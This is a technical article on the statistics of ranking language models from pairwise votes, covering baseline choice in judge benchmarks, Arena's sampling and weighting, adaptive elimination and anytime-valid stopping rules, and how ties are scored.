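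Detecting a 10-point gap between two models at 80% power takes about 9,500 votes if they are compared directly, and about 38,000 if each is compared only with an equally strong baseline. If the baseline is 400 points weaker, each vote carries a third of the information and the total rises to about 115,000. These figures assume independent votes. An automatic benchmark that uses the same prompts and baseline answers for both models can need somewhat fewer comparisons, because an unusually good baseline answer counts against both.

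Using an outside baseline is less of a disadvantage when the goal is to rank a whole field. For m equally strong models and N votes, the variance of the estimated difference between two models is 4(m − 1)/N if every pair meets equally often, and 8m/N with an outside baseline. The baseline's variance is therefore 4 times as large for two models but only 2.2 times as large for ten. In the table above, the strong baseline matches the equal schedule for the two leaders, because 16 of the 17 pairs that involve a leader are lopsided.

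### Why automatic benchmarks still use baselines

If every model is compared with one baseline instead of with every other model, the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of models instead of its square. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested both designs on 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Comparing all pairs took 173,250 judgements per judge, while using one baseline took about 16,500. Adding a 23rd model would take another 16,500 judgements with all pairs and 750 with a baseline.

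A fixed baseline is also convenient because new entries don't change the existing models' win rates, and the operator can generate the baseline's answers once and distribute them with the prompts. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such benchmarks, still supports four that use fixed baselines. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, it supplies ready-made answers from models such as gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Today's leading models would probably beat that version on most prompts, so most verdicts would do little to show which of those models is better.

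Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared each resulting ranking with the one from comparing all pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best baseline, with a Kendall's tau of 0.957, and o3 was the worst, with 0.818. About 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order with Gemma, and about 21 with o3. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to rank the others.

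A prompt is informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any baseline. Detecting a 55–45 advantage on informative prompts takes 617 of them with a one-sided test at 80% power. That would require about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3. The benchmark has only 750, so it can't reliably separate models this close with either baseline.

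For a full ranking, the paper recommends choosing a baseline from the middle of the field. A baseline nearer the top is better when the goal is only to find the best model, because a middling one may lose to all the contenders. The paper similarly notes that the best baseline depends on the models being compared. It also suggests testing possible baselines on a small sample first, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative ones. For three or fewer models, it recommends comparing all pairs, which takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

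### Arena's sampling policy

Arena has less reason to fix a baseline because its users constantly supply new prompts. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The policy does not give the actual probabilities, so outsiders can't use it to work out how often two models should meet.

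In April 2026, Arena still gave showing new and leading public models more often as an example of these adjustments. The current version omits the example and doesn't indicate whether the practice has ended. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) gave two reasons for the practice: users want access to the best models, and new models need votes quickly. Showing the best models more often also helps identify the winner, because it produces more votes comparing the top contenders.

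Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, including several variants at once. Every battle must include at least one public model, so two unreleased models never meet, and the graph connects them only through public ones. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% of battles can involve an unreleased one. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. People disagree about how fairly these rules treat different companies.

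### Placement matches and proximity sampling

Inclusion Arena, a platform that collects votes inside ordinary apps, puts much more weight on close matchups. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 501,003 comparisons of 49 models by 46,611 users, nearly all from an app for chatting with fictional characters. The app occasionally shows two or three anonymous answers during a conversation and asks the user to pick the best.

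A new model begins with placement matches. These follow a binary search like the one described earlier, with a set number of battles against each opponent. The search stops when the result is close to even or fewer than three models remain in the range. In one simulation, the new model fought only ten battles against each opponent. A model 100 points better than its opponent would lose such a series 11% of the time and draw it 16% of the time, so the first placement is only a rough guess.

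After placement, proximity sampling pairs only models whose ratings are within a set number of points of each other, favouring pairs that have met least often. The ratings come from earlier votes, but the operator fixes the threshold and the rule in advance.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 points and found that scores were most accurate with a threshold of about 150 points. A narrower threshold left the graph poorly connected, and a wider one used votes on lopsided matchups. In a related calculation, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the scores, compared with random pairing, by 37% with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million.

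The benefit was smaller in a replay of 1,093,875 real votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena. Proximity sampling with narrow thresholds did worse than Arena's own order of battles, and matched it only when the threshold reached about 250 points. With a suitable threshold, it needed 66% of the votes to reach a typical error of about 3 points, roughly an eighth fewer than the 75% Arena's order needed. Requiring models to have a minimum number of comparisons with others made the results worse, because the data often had too few close opponents and the extra votes went to lopsided pairs.

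They also resampled the platform's live data and compared it with a synthetic dataset of the same size with random pairings. Most scores varied less under proximity sampling, even for 11 of the 15 models that had fewer battles under that method. But none of these experiments measured how often the best model came first. The simulations also generated votes from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they couldn't show what happens when votes don't follow it.

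### Correcting for an uneven schedule

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, an uneven schedule makes some scores less precise but doesn't bias them. If the model is wrong, the pairs with the most votes have the most influence on the fit, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). This is why changing the number of B–C votes changed the leader in the earlier example.

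The usual correction is to weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimize

sum over all votes of [1 / P(pair)] × penalty

where P(pair) is the chance that the platform showed that pair, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the actual result. If A meets B nine times as often as it meets C, each A–B vote gets a ninth of the weight of an A–C vote, and both pairs count equally overall. The fit then estimates the scores that an equal schedule would give, whatever schedule the platform used.

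Weighting widens the margin of error. When Arena introduced an improved version of its weighting in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. Sargent and colleagues found that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics table, one of the smaller ones, could have held any rank from 1 to 29.

Inverse weighting loses the most precision when an operator has deliberately concentrated votes on the leaders. In the ten-model example, the schedule that favours the two leaders gives them 4,600 direct votes and every other pair 100. Inverse weighting gives those 4,600 votes the same total weight as the 100 votes on any other pair. The margin of error on the gap between the leaders rises from ±10 to ±34, slightly wider than if every pair had met equally often.

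Weighting also can't supply missing matchups. Arena says its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, but the formula requires every pair to have some chance of being matched, and a retired model can't be matched with one added later. Arena still has to infer the result of that matchup from other pairs, and the inference may be wrong if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

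These drawbacks are another reason to publish the direct result between the leaders alongside the weighted table. That result counts every vote between them equally, so the rest of the schedule can't bias it and the extra votes keep their full benefit.

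## Choosing matchups from the results so far, and when to stop

A schedule that favours the leaders works only if the operator knows which models lead. With adaptive sampling, the operator learns this from the votes, using the results so far to choose each new pair. In the earlier field of ten models, two leaders were 10 points apart and the other eight models were about 400 points behind. When the operator spread 9,000 votes evenly, the better leader came first 73% of the time. If the operator instead starts with 20 votes on each of the 45 pairs, or 900 in total, the 400-point gap is large enough for those votes to show which two models lead. The operator can then use the remaining 8,100 votes to compare the two leaders, and the better one comes first about 99.5% of the time.

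Once a model is clearly not the best, more votes on it add almost no information about which model is. The number of votes saved by dropping such models early depends on how far each one is from the best. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) compares the votes that fixed and adaptive schedules need. A fixed schedule gives every model as many votes as it takes to separate the top two. With an adaptive schedule, each model needs votes in proportion to 1/gap², where the gap is its own distance from the best. If the average win rates of m models are evenly spaced, the total grows roughly as m³ for the fixed schedule and m² for the adaptive one. If all the rivals are equally close to the best model, none can be dropped early and the two schedules need about the same number of votes.

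### Chatbot Arena's rule from 2024

Chiang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule for Chatbot Arena that draws each pair with a probability proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and σ² is the estimated variance of its result. The expression measures how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. It is close to σ/(2n^1.5), so a pair with 100 votes is eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400 votes and the same variance.

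They tested the rule on simulated votes generated from a Bradley-Terry fit to 213,576 real ones. To estimate the win rates of all pairs to a precision of 0.2, random sampling needed 6,800 votes, 54% more than the adaptive rule's 4,400. To estimate the Bradley-Terry scores to a precision of 0.3, random sampling needed 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the adaptive rule's 16,400. The difference is probably smaller for the scores because the fit already uses indirect evidence to fill in pairs with few votes.

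The rule is also poorly suited to finding the best model, because it narrows intervals throughout the table and gives two models at the bottom as much priority as two at the top. Arena no longer uses it, and sampling under the current policy is typically uniform.

### Dropping models that can't be the best

Heckel and colleagues' own method, Active Ranking, drops models as the evidence against them builds up. In each round, every model still in contention meets one opponent drawn at random from the whole field. The operator updates each contender's share of wins and drops any model that trails the leader by more than a set margin. The leader wins once it is ahead of the runner-up by the same margin. After t rounds with m models and an allowed error rate of δ, the margin is

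4 × √(ln(125 m ln(1.12 t)/δ) / t)

With ten models and an error rate of 5%, the margin is still 14 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. Heckel and colleagues found this margin wider than necessary, and the formula they used in their simulations gives about 3 points.

"Best" here means the highest average win rate, a definition that can make finding the best model much harder than necessary. Suppose there are 100 models and the better of any two wins two votes out of three on average. About 70 direct votes would show that the best model beats the second best. But their average win rates differ by only a third of a percentage point, because both beat the other 98 models equally often. Detecting that difference would take about 300,000 votes for each model.

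Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid this by comparing models head to head with a strong contender, the pivot. Their procedure for finding the single best model, SEEBS, repeats these steps:

1. Set a threshold, which starts at one half and halves in every round.
2. Find a pivot that is probably within a third of the threshold of the best model, using a knockout with long matches.
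3. Compare every other remaining model with the pivot until it is clearly better or clearly worse, or until the votes reach a cap.
4. Drop the models that are worse by a clear enough margin, and start the next round unless only one model remains.

SEEKS extends the procedure to finding the top k models. It uses a pivot ranked close to kth place. In each round, it accepts the models clearly above the pivot, drops those clearly below it, and keeps the rest for another round.

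SEEBS eliminates models far behind the best in the early rounds with few votes, but close ones take many more. A model 10 points behind the best wins 1.4 percentage points less than half of the votes between them, so it can easily survive until the threshold falls to about that level, in the sixth or seventh round. By the fifth round, at an overall error rate of 5%, the cap is about 170,000 votes per pair. A plain comparison of the two models needs only 3,270 votes to put the better one ahead 95% of the time, but whoever plans it has to know the gap beforehand. SEEBS's guarantee holds for any gap.

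The proof for SEEKS and SEEBS assumes strong stochastic transitivity and that A's margin over C is never larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Ren and colleagues tested the methods on win rates from an Irish election with 12 candidates and a web-search dataset with 28 pages, neither of which satisfies these conditions. Every run still returned the right answer, judged by average win rate. That is encouraging, but two datasets can't show how the methods would perform with a cycle among the leaders.

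### How little the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Active Ranking makes no assumption about the pattern of win rates. A method that knows the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula can also learn about A and B from their results against C. Heckel and colleagues proved that, in adaptive ranking, knowing the formula reduces the number of votes needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that every model has a reasonable chance of beating every other.

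Their theorem gives a minimum for any method that is reliable on Bradley-Terry data, even one that knows the formula is right:

expected votes ≥ c × ln(1/(2δ)) × sum of 1/gap²

The gaps are differences in average win rate, and the constant c depends on how lopsided the matchups can be. It is 0.164 if no model wins more than five votes in eight against any other (a lead of 89 points) and 0.07 if none wins more than three in four (191 points). For a field that spans 400 points, the same formula gives about 0.005, so the theorem allows for much larger savings there. If the better model always wins, finding the best becomes a sorting problem. A sorting method then needs on the order of m log m comparisons, while Active Ranking needs on the order of m² log m.

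In simulations with ten models, Active Ranking did as well as or better than two methods that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win rates were close to 100%. When Heckel and colleagues replaced a fraction of the Bradley-Terry win rates with random numbers, the other two methods often failed, but Active Ranking kept finding the right answer. Today's leading models are within a few dozen points of each other, so an operator choosing among them loses little by not relying on the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula is more useful at the start, when the field still includes models hundreds of points apart.

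### The designer and the adversary

Elimination methods use their votes in a sensible order but don't divide them among pairs in the best proportions. Goldberger and Rudi worked out those proportions by treating the search as a game. A designer decides what share of the votes each pair of models gets, and an adversary then picks the pair that this design is most likely to put in the wrong order. Only pairs with one model inside the true top k and one outside count, because swapping two models on the same side doesn't change which models are in the top k. When the goal is to find the single best model, these are the pairs that include it.

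To measure how exposed a pair is, take the set of strengths that comes closest to explaining the votes while reversing that pair. Each vote is on average a little more probable under the true strengths than under this alternative, and the average difference in log-probability is the evidence per vote. The adversary picks the pair with the least evidence, and the designer chooses shares to make that minimum as large as possible. The value they reach is Γ*. Any method that keeps its error rate below δ, whatever the true strengths are, needs on average at least about

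log(1/δ) / Γ*

votes when δ is small. Goldberger and Rudi proved that their algorithm meets this bound exactly in the limit as δ approaches zero, including the constant. SEEKS matches the known lower bounds only up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

With two models there is only one pair to compare, and the closest alternative makes them equal. If the better one wins with probability p, then

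Γ* = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≈ 2(p − 0.5)²

For a 10-point gap, p is 0.5144 and Γ* is 0.000414. At a 1% error rate, log(1/δ) is 4.605, so the leading term is about 11,100 votes. An operator who knew beforehand that the gap was 10 points would need only about 6,500 votes to pick the better model 99% of the time. The leading term is larger because it applies to a method that has to work for every gap. For the 7-point gap at the top of Arena's November table, the leading term is about 22,700 votes, and for September's 2-point gap it is about 278,000.

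The example can be extended with a third model, C, 100 points behind the leader. If the designer gave every vote to the top two, the adversary would pick the leader and C, because no vote would rule out C as the best. Comparisons with C need only about 1% of the votes, or 116 in addition to the 11,100, to make a mistake about C as unlikely as one about the runner-up.

The designer in this game knows the true strengths, and an operator doesn't. The algorithm therefore learns the right shares as it goes, in a loop:

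1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes so far, which gives a provisional top k.
2. Sample the pair that is furthest behind its target share. A slowly shrinking part of the votes goes evenly to all pairs, in case the early estimates are wrong.
3. Test whether to stop. With the new vote in the fit, force a pair that straddles the boundary into the opposite order, refit, and record how much less probable the votes become. Stop if even the pair that is easiest to reverse passes a threshold.
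4. Update the target shares, moving votes towards the comparisons that best rule out the reversals the adversary would choose.

Testing every boundary pair takes a lot of computation when there are many models, but the operator can reduce this by running the test only occasionally, which requires few extra votes.

### Where the older methods won

Goldberger and Rudi compared their algorithm with Active Ranking, SEEKS and a variant of SEEKS in 100 simulated runs per setting, with δ = 0.01. They varied the number of models with k fixed at five, then varied k with the number of models fixed at 100. All the methods returned the correct top k in every run, so the comparison was about how many votes each one used.

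| Simulated field | Result for the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Random strengths within a fixed range | Fewer votes than every older method |
| Strengths 0.1 apart (about 17 rating points) | Close to a version that knew the true strengths, but its votes rose with the number of models while those of SEEKS did not |
| Transitive win rates that break the Bradley-Terry formula | Competitive, with votes again rising in larger fields |

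The weak point is the stopping threshold, which equals log(1/δ) plus two safety terms. One grows with the logarithm of the number of votes, and the other is λ/2 times the sum of the squared log-strengths, where λ is a positive constant. Both terms become unimportant as δ approaches zero, but they still matter at δ = 1%. In the two-model example with λ = 1, they roughly double the threshold, so the algorithm would typically stop after about 22,400 votes instead of 11,100.

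The problem is much worse when the models' strengths are widely spread. For 100 models spaced 0.1 apart, the term for the squared strengths is about 417 with λ = 1, compared with 4.6 for log(1/δ). The algorithm may have chosen its matchups almost perfectly and still not have reached the threshold for stopping. Goldberger and Rudi note that in some settings the older methods beat even the version that was given the true strengths, which used the same threshold. An operator could reduce the problem by dropping the obviously weak models in a preliminary stage and running the algorithm on the rest.

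*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than more adaptive rules in a related problem, choosing test questions to estimate a single model's score.

### Why an ordinary interval stops too early

Many operators would use a simpler stopping rule: watch the leaderboard and stop when the 95% interval for the difference between the top two models first excludes zero. With this rule, they would name a false winner much more than 5% of the time. The 5% error rate applies to a single look after a fixed number of votes. Each further look is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck, and the operator stops the first time it does.

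A calculation that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969 shows how the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good models rises with the number of evenly spaced looks at the results.

| Looks | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If votes are unlimited and the interval is checked after each one, it is certain to exclude zero eventually. When the two models differ only very slightly, stopping early in this way ranks the weaker one first nearly half the time.

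Comparing more models creates more chances for error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering the same 2,000 test questions and checked their ranks 200 times along the way. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same methods produced errors in less than 4% of runs. When the models' accuracies differed by 0.4 percentage points, repeated checks led to errors in 5% to 12% of runs, so exact ties are the worst case. The models answered exam-style questions instead of meeting in battles, but the cause of the errors is the same. Zhou, Ye and colleagues, in *CELEUS*, make the same criticism of existing methods that keep updating a confidence interval until it is narrow enough.

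### Rules that allow continuous checking

An "anytime-valid" rule keeps its error rate however often the operator checks the results. One way to build such a rule is to imagine a gambler who bets that A will beat B. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fraction f of current wealth on each vote, so a win for A multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If A is no better than B, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds one unit. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

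A second gambler bets on B. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the operator allows a 2.5% error rate for each gambler and stops when either one has 40 units. Since the limit covers the whole history of the wealth, the operator can check the results after every vote. The platform can also use past results to choose the next pair, because the next bet is fair whatever those results were.

The size of the stake affects only the speed. If A leads by 10 points, the best stake is about 2.9% of the gambler's wealth, and the gambler typically reaches 40 units after about 8,900 votes. With stakes above about 5.8%, the gambler tends to go broke even though A is better. Nobody knows the right stake in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average over five gamblers with stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. With a 10-point gap, nearly all the winnings come from the 3% gambler, who has to reach 200 units for the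 average to reach 40. That takes about 12,800 votes, while a test with one planned look needs 9,500 for 80% power. But if the gap is 100 points, the gamblers stop after about 135 votes, while the planned test still collects all 9,500. With a 2-point gap, even the 3% stake is too high, so an operator who wants to separate leaders that close has to add smaller stakes.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERPANT, a method of this kind for adaptively chosen battles between language models. It tests every ordered pair of models and divides the error rate equally among the tests. If it finds that A beats B and B beats C, it also places A above C. With 427 models there are 181,902 ordered pairs, so at a 5% error rate the required wealth rises from 40 to about 3.6 million. Wealth grows exponentially when one model really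 is better, so reaching the higher level takes only about four times as many votes on a given pair.

Valid rules can also drop models one by one. Khosravi and Huo proved that in their method an evaluator may retire a model at any time, for any reason based on the scores so far, if the model's wealth stays at its current value from then on. Using the MMLU results of 395 language models, identifying the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. In a separate simulation, retiring each model once its own status was clear took 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop together. Their method needs every active model to answer the same questions, so it doesn't apply to Arena's votes, but the figures show how much work goes into testing models that were never in contention.

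Tests that stay valid under continuous checking have less power to detect real differences. Chiang and colleagues tried tests based on the same theory to screen Arena's users for abnormal voting, but the tests detected too little. They instead checked each user at five random points in the first 100 votes, allowing each check a fifth of the total error rate. An operator comparing models can also limit the number of checks. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each one, instead of 1.96, keeps the total error rate at 5%.

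The simplest valid method is to find two finalists with any adaptive rule, then collect a fixed number of fresh votes between them and check the result only once, when all the votes are in. An ordinary 95% interval is correct for those votes because the earlier results influenced them only through the choice of finalists.

All these methods need a way to stop without a winner. If two models are equally good, a rule that waits for one to pull ahead should run forever, unless it makes an error, which is unlikely. Ren and colleagues' procedures have a version that accepts any model within a set distance of the best. An operator who considers gaps below 10 points unimportant can set that distance to 1.4 percentage points. Otherwise, the operator can fix a maximum number of votes and report the result as undecided if they run out before there is a winner.

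### When models, prompts or voters change

These guarantees, like the Bradley-Terry model, assume that win chances are fixed and votes are independent. Public platforms break both assumptions, and adaptive sampling can make the consequences worse.

A company may update a hosted model after the operator has dropped it, but an elimination method won't compare it again. If the company updates the leading model instead, the early votes apply only to the old version. The gamblers' wealth can then correctly show that A used to be better than B, even though B is better now. An operator who learns of an update should therefore count the new version's votes from zero.

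Khosravi and Huo's method requires a fixed list of models, but new models keep joining a leaderboard, so its operator has to decide how to allocate the allowed error. SEEBS has a similar problem because its number of rounds is unlimited, so it gives round t an error allowance of 6δ/(π²t²), which adds up to δ over all rounds. An operator could do the same for newcomers that challenge the leader. The first would get 61% of the total allowance and the second 15%. The hundredth would get so little that it would need about 3.6 times as many votes as the first for the same verdict. Alternatively, the operator could promise a 5% error rate for each challenge separately and accept that some of the verdicts over a year will be wrong.

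Changes in the mix of prompts are harder to notice. Suppose A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of writing prompts, and users send equal numbers of each over the year. A then wins 52.5% overall. In a week when 80% of the prompts are about writing, A wins only 48%, and an elimination method that settles the matchup that week may permanently drop the better model. With a random schedule, every pair gets some votes from the unusual week, but they are a small share of that pair's total. Spreading each decision over several weeks reduces the risk, as does occasionally bringing back models that were narrowly eliminated.

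A public leaderboard has to keep some random matchups for another reason. Sargent and colleagues studied platforms that supplement human votes with a language model's predictions of those votes. They proved that unless the predictions are perfect, the platform can't phase out random sampling and still estimate the whole ranking reliably. Their proof assumes that the mix of prompts stays fixed.

Several votes from one user give less information than the same number from different users. If each user votes ten times on the same two models, and the correlation between two votes from one user is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large as for independent votes. The 9,500 votes that should be enough to detect a 10-point gap then give only as much information as 5,000 independent votes. Few users see the same pair twice when matchups are random, but an adaptive method may narrow the field to two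 models, and every later vote from a returning user is then about the same pair.

Repeat voters also undermine the betting argument. Someone who has chosen A five times will probably choose A again, so a bet on their sixth vote is no longer fair, even if the public is evenly split. The operator can count one vote per user in the final comparison, or combine each user's votes into a single result before placing the bet.

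## Counting ties

The vote totals in the last few sections mostly leave out ties, but Arena users often decline to pick a winner. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each of three Arena datasets, which cover text chats, web search and images.

### What a tie can mean

A voter may click "tie" because the two answers are equally good, because the prompt is so easy that almost any model would answer it the same way, or because the prompt is so dangerous that both models refuse. Some voters probably click "tie" because they don't want to read two long answers. "Both are bad" usually means that the prompt was too hard for both models.

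Only the first kind of tie is evidence that two models are close in strength. A tie on an easy prompt doesn't show how the models would compare on a hard one, and a tie from someone who read neither answer shows nothing about the models. The vote doesn't record why the voter chose a tie.

There is no standard way to score a vote of "both are bad". LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes that record it separately from ordinary ties, but Arena's scoring code has treated the two alike. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same data, scores an ordinary tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Anyone who fitted a Bradley-Terry model to those scores without separating "both are bad" votes from losses would credit the other model with a win, even though the voter had rejected its answer too.

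### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the decisive votes. *Model Rankings*, from the German research institute MPI-SWS, reports head-to-head win rates this way.

A second treatment gives each model half a win. If P is the chance that A beats B under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win for A multiplies the likelihood by P, a win for B multiplies it by 1 − P, and a tie multiplies it by

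√(P × (1 − P))

This factor is largest when P is one half, so every tie pulls the two scores together.

The third treatment gives ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a voter perceives some difference between the answers and declares a tie if it is below a threshold. With strengths a and b,

P(A beats B) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(θa + b)]

The fit estimates θ along with the strengths. When θ is 1, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Davidson's model, from 1970, instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

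P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Two equally strong models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a tie rate of 30% between them corresponds to a ν of about 0.86. Among decisive votes, the odds of A beating B are still a to b, as in Bradley-Terry.

### Arena's weighting

Arena's early Bradley-Terry code used half-wins but doubled every count. A decisive vote counted as two wins for the preferred model, and a tie as one win and one loss for each side. Doubling the counts squares every factor in the likelihood, which doesn't change the strengths that maximize it. If the code hadn't doubled decisive votes too, a tie would have carried twice the weight of a win. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the code, which puts "tie" and "both are bad" in the same category.

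However, the doubling can distort error bars, because ordinary regression software would treat 1,000 votes as 2,000 independent ones. For evenly matched models with 30% ties, the software's confidence intervals would be about 15% too narrow. Resampling the original votes avoids this problem, as do the sandwich standard errors described earlier.

Arena almost certainly still counts a tie as half a win. Arena says it has logged every change to its methodology since July 2025, and as of 26 October 2026 its changelog listed no change to how ties are scored. The published margins are also consistent with this. In September, the published margin for claude-fable-5.1-max was ±11 points. With 30% ties, the margin would be about ±10.6 if ties were counted as half-wins and about ±15 if they were dropped.

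One newer source of votes has no ties. In the battles that Arena creates from one-model chats, users can pick either response or skip, and Arena discards the skips. Suppose model A beats model C in 60% of decisive votes. A leads by 70 points in these battles, but in ordinary battles with 30% ties counted as half-wins, A scores 57% and leads by 49 points. A model's combined score therefore depends partly on what share of its votes comes from each source. The terms that Arena added to the fit for these battles correct other biases but not this one, which should have little effect on the order as long as competing models get similar shares of both kinds of vote.

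A tie can also affect the next comparison. After voting, Arena users can continue the conversation with two new models. According to LMArena, both new models receive the winning answer if there was one, but after a tie each receives the previous answer from its own side. The two models then answer the same follow-up with different conversation histories, so the quality of the earlier answers can give one of them an advantage. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's release came after the first vote in a session.

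### A change of leader

With only two models, all these treatments put the same one first, because ties never favour either side. With three or more, the choice can change the leader. Suppose each pair of models has 100 votes:

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| A against C | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| B against C | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Setting C's rating to 0 gives these scores:

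| Treatment | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 175 | 163 | A |
| Half a win each | 114 | 120 | B |
| Rao-Kupper | 129 | 143 | B |
| Davidson | 172 | 181 | B |

With ties dropped, A and B are even against each other, but A ranks first because it wins 75% of its votes against C, while B wins only 71%. Counting each tie as half a win puts B first, with 117.5 points from 200 votes to A's 115. Davidson's model must give the same order as half-wins here, because its fit matches each model's actual wins plus half its ties, and every pair has the same number of votes. The leads are well within the margin of error for 300 votes, but the rankings would still differ if more votes came in at the same proportions.

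The ratings in different rows aren't on the same scale. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gaps, so a 100-point lead among decisive votes becomes about 69 points when 30% of votes are ties. Gaps on two leaderboards that treat ties differently aren't directly comparable.

Either A or B can reasonably rank first. Compared with C, A gives a better answer on 45% of prompts and a worse one on 15%, while B gives a better answer on 60% and a worse one on 25%. B therefore has the larger net advantage, 35 percentage points against 30, but someone replacing C who mainly wants to avoid complaints might still choose A. For a general ranking, counting ties as half-wins seems the better default, because dropping them hides how often the choice of model makes no difference.

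The leader changes in this example only because A ties more often than B does against C. If every pair had the same tie rate and the same number of votes, dropping ties and splitting them would always give the same order. Arena's users write their prompts before they know which models will answer, so easy prompts should add about the same share of ties to every pair. Those ties would shrink the gaps between models without reordering them. A model that changes places when the operator drops ties probably has an unusual tie rate, perhaps because its answers closely resemble its rivals'.

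### Fitting tie models to Arena's votes

A single threshold for all pairs can't represent such differences. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (ICLR 2025) generalizes the Rao-Kupper model by giving each pair its own threshold. Thousands of thresholds would be too many to estimate well, so the method builds each one from a few numbers for each of the two models. This allows for two models that tie often even though they aren't close in strength.

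On the votes used for fitting, the error in predicted ties fell from 103.5 to 15.8 on the paper's measure. The improvement was smaller on held-out votes, which suggests that some of the added detail described noise. Different versions of the model produced nearly the same ranking, with Kendall's tau between 0.96 and 1 and stable top places. A tau of 0.96 means that two rankings order 2% of pairs differently.

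A tie model is therefore most useful for predicting how often people will see a difference between two models. Two models with equal ratings could tie on 20% of prompts or on 60%, and a buyer might want to know which it is. These results give little reason to replace half-wins with a more complicated formula when deciding first place on Arena.

### Do ties reflect the prompt?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ties help predict later votes. They went through about 160,000 votes in chronological order, used the current ratings to predict each result as a win, a loss or a tie, and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they left the ratings unchanged after each tie but still predicted ties.

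| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

(TrueSkill is a rating system Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live.) Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come just from using less data. But the gain was small. On the web-search votes, accuracy under Bradley-Terry rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The Bradley-Terry version in this test also adjusted its ratings after every vote, as Elo does, whereas Arena fits all its votes at once, so the test doesn't show that Arena's ranking would improve if it dropped ties.

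To find out where ties come from, Tang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were less likely on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people have stronger reactions to creative writing. Most other ratings made no significant difference. If the usual tie rate is 35%, the rate on the easiest prompts is about 48%, so difficulty explains only some of the ties.

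They also found that the gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often the models tied. Ties became less common, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps. They conclude that ties largely don't show equal ability.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard statistical models of ties predict something similar. Under Davidson's model, if equally strong AI models tie 35% of the time, those 100 points apart tie 34% of the time and those 200 points apart tie 32% of the time. A nearly flat tie rate is therefore compatible with voters clicking "tie" whenever they see no clear difference. Either way, one tie is very little evidence of whether two AI models are closely matched.

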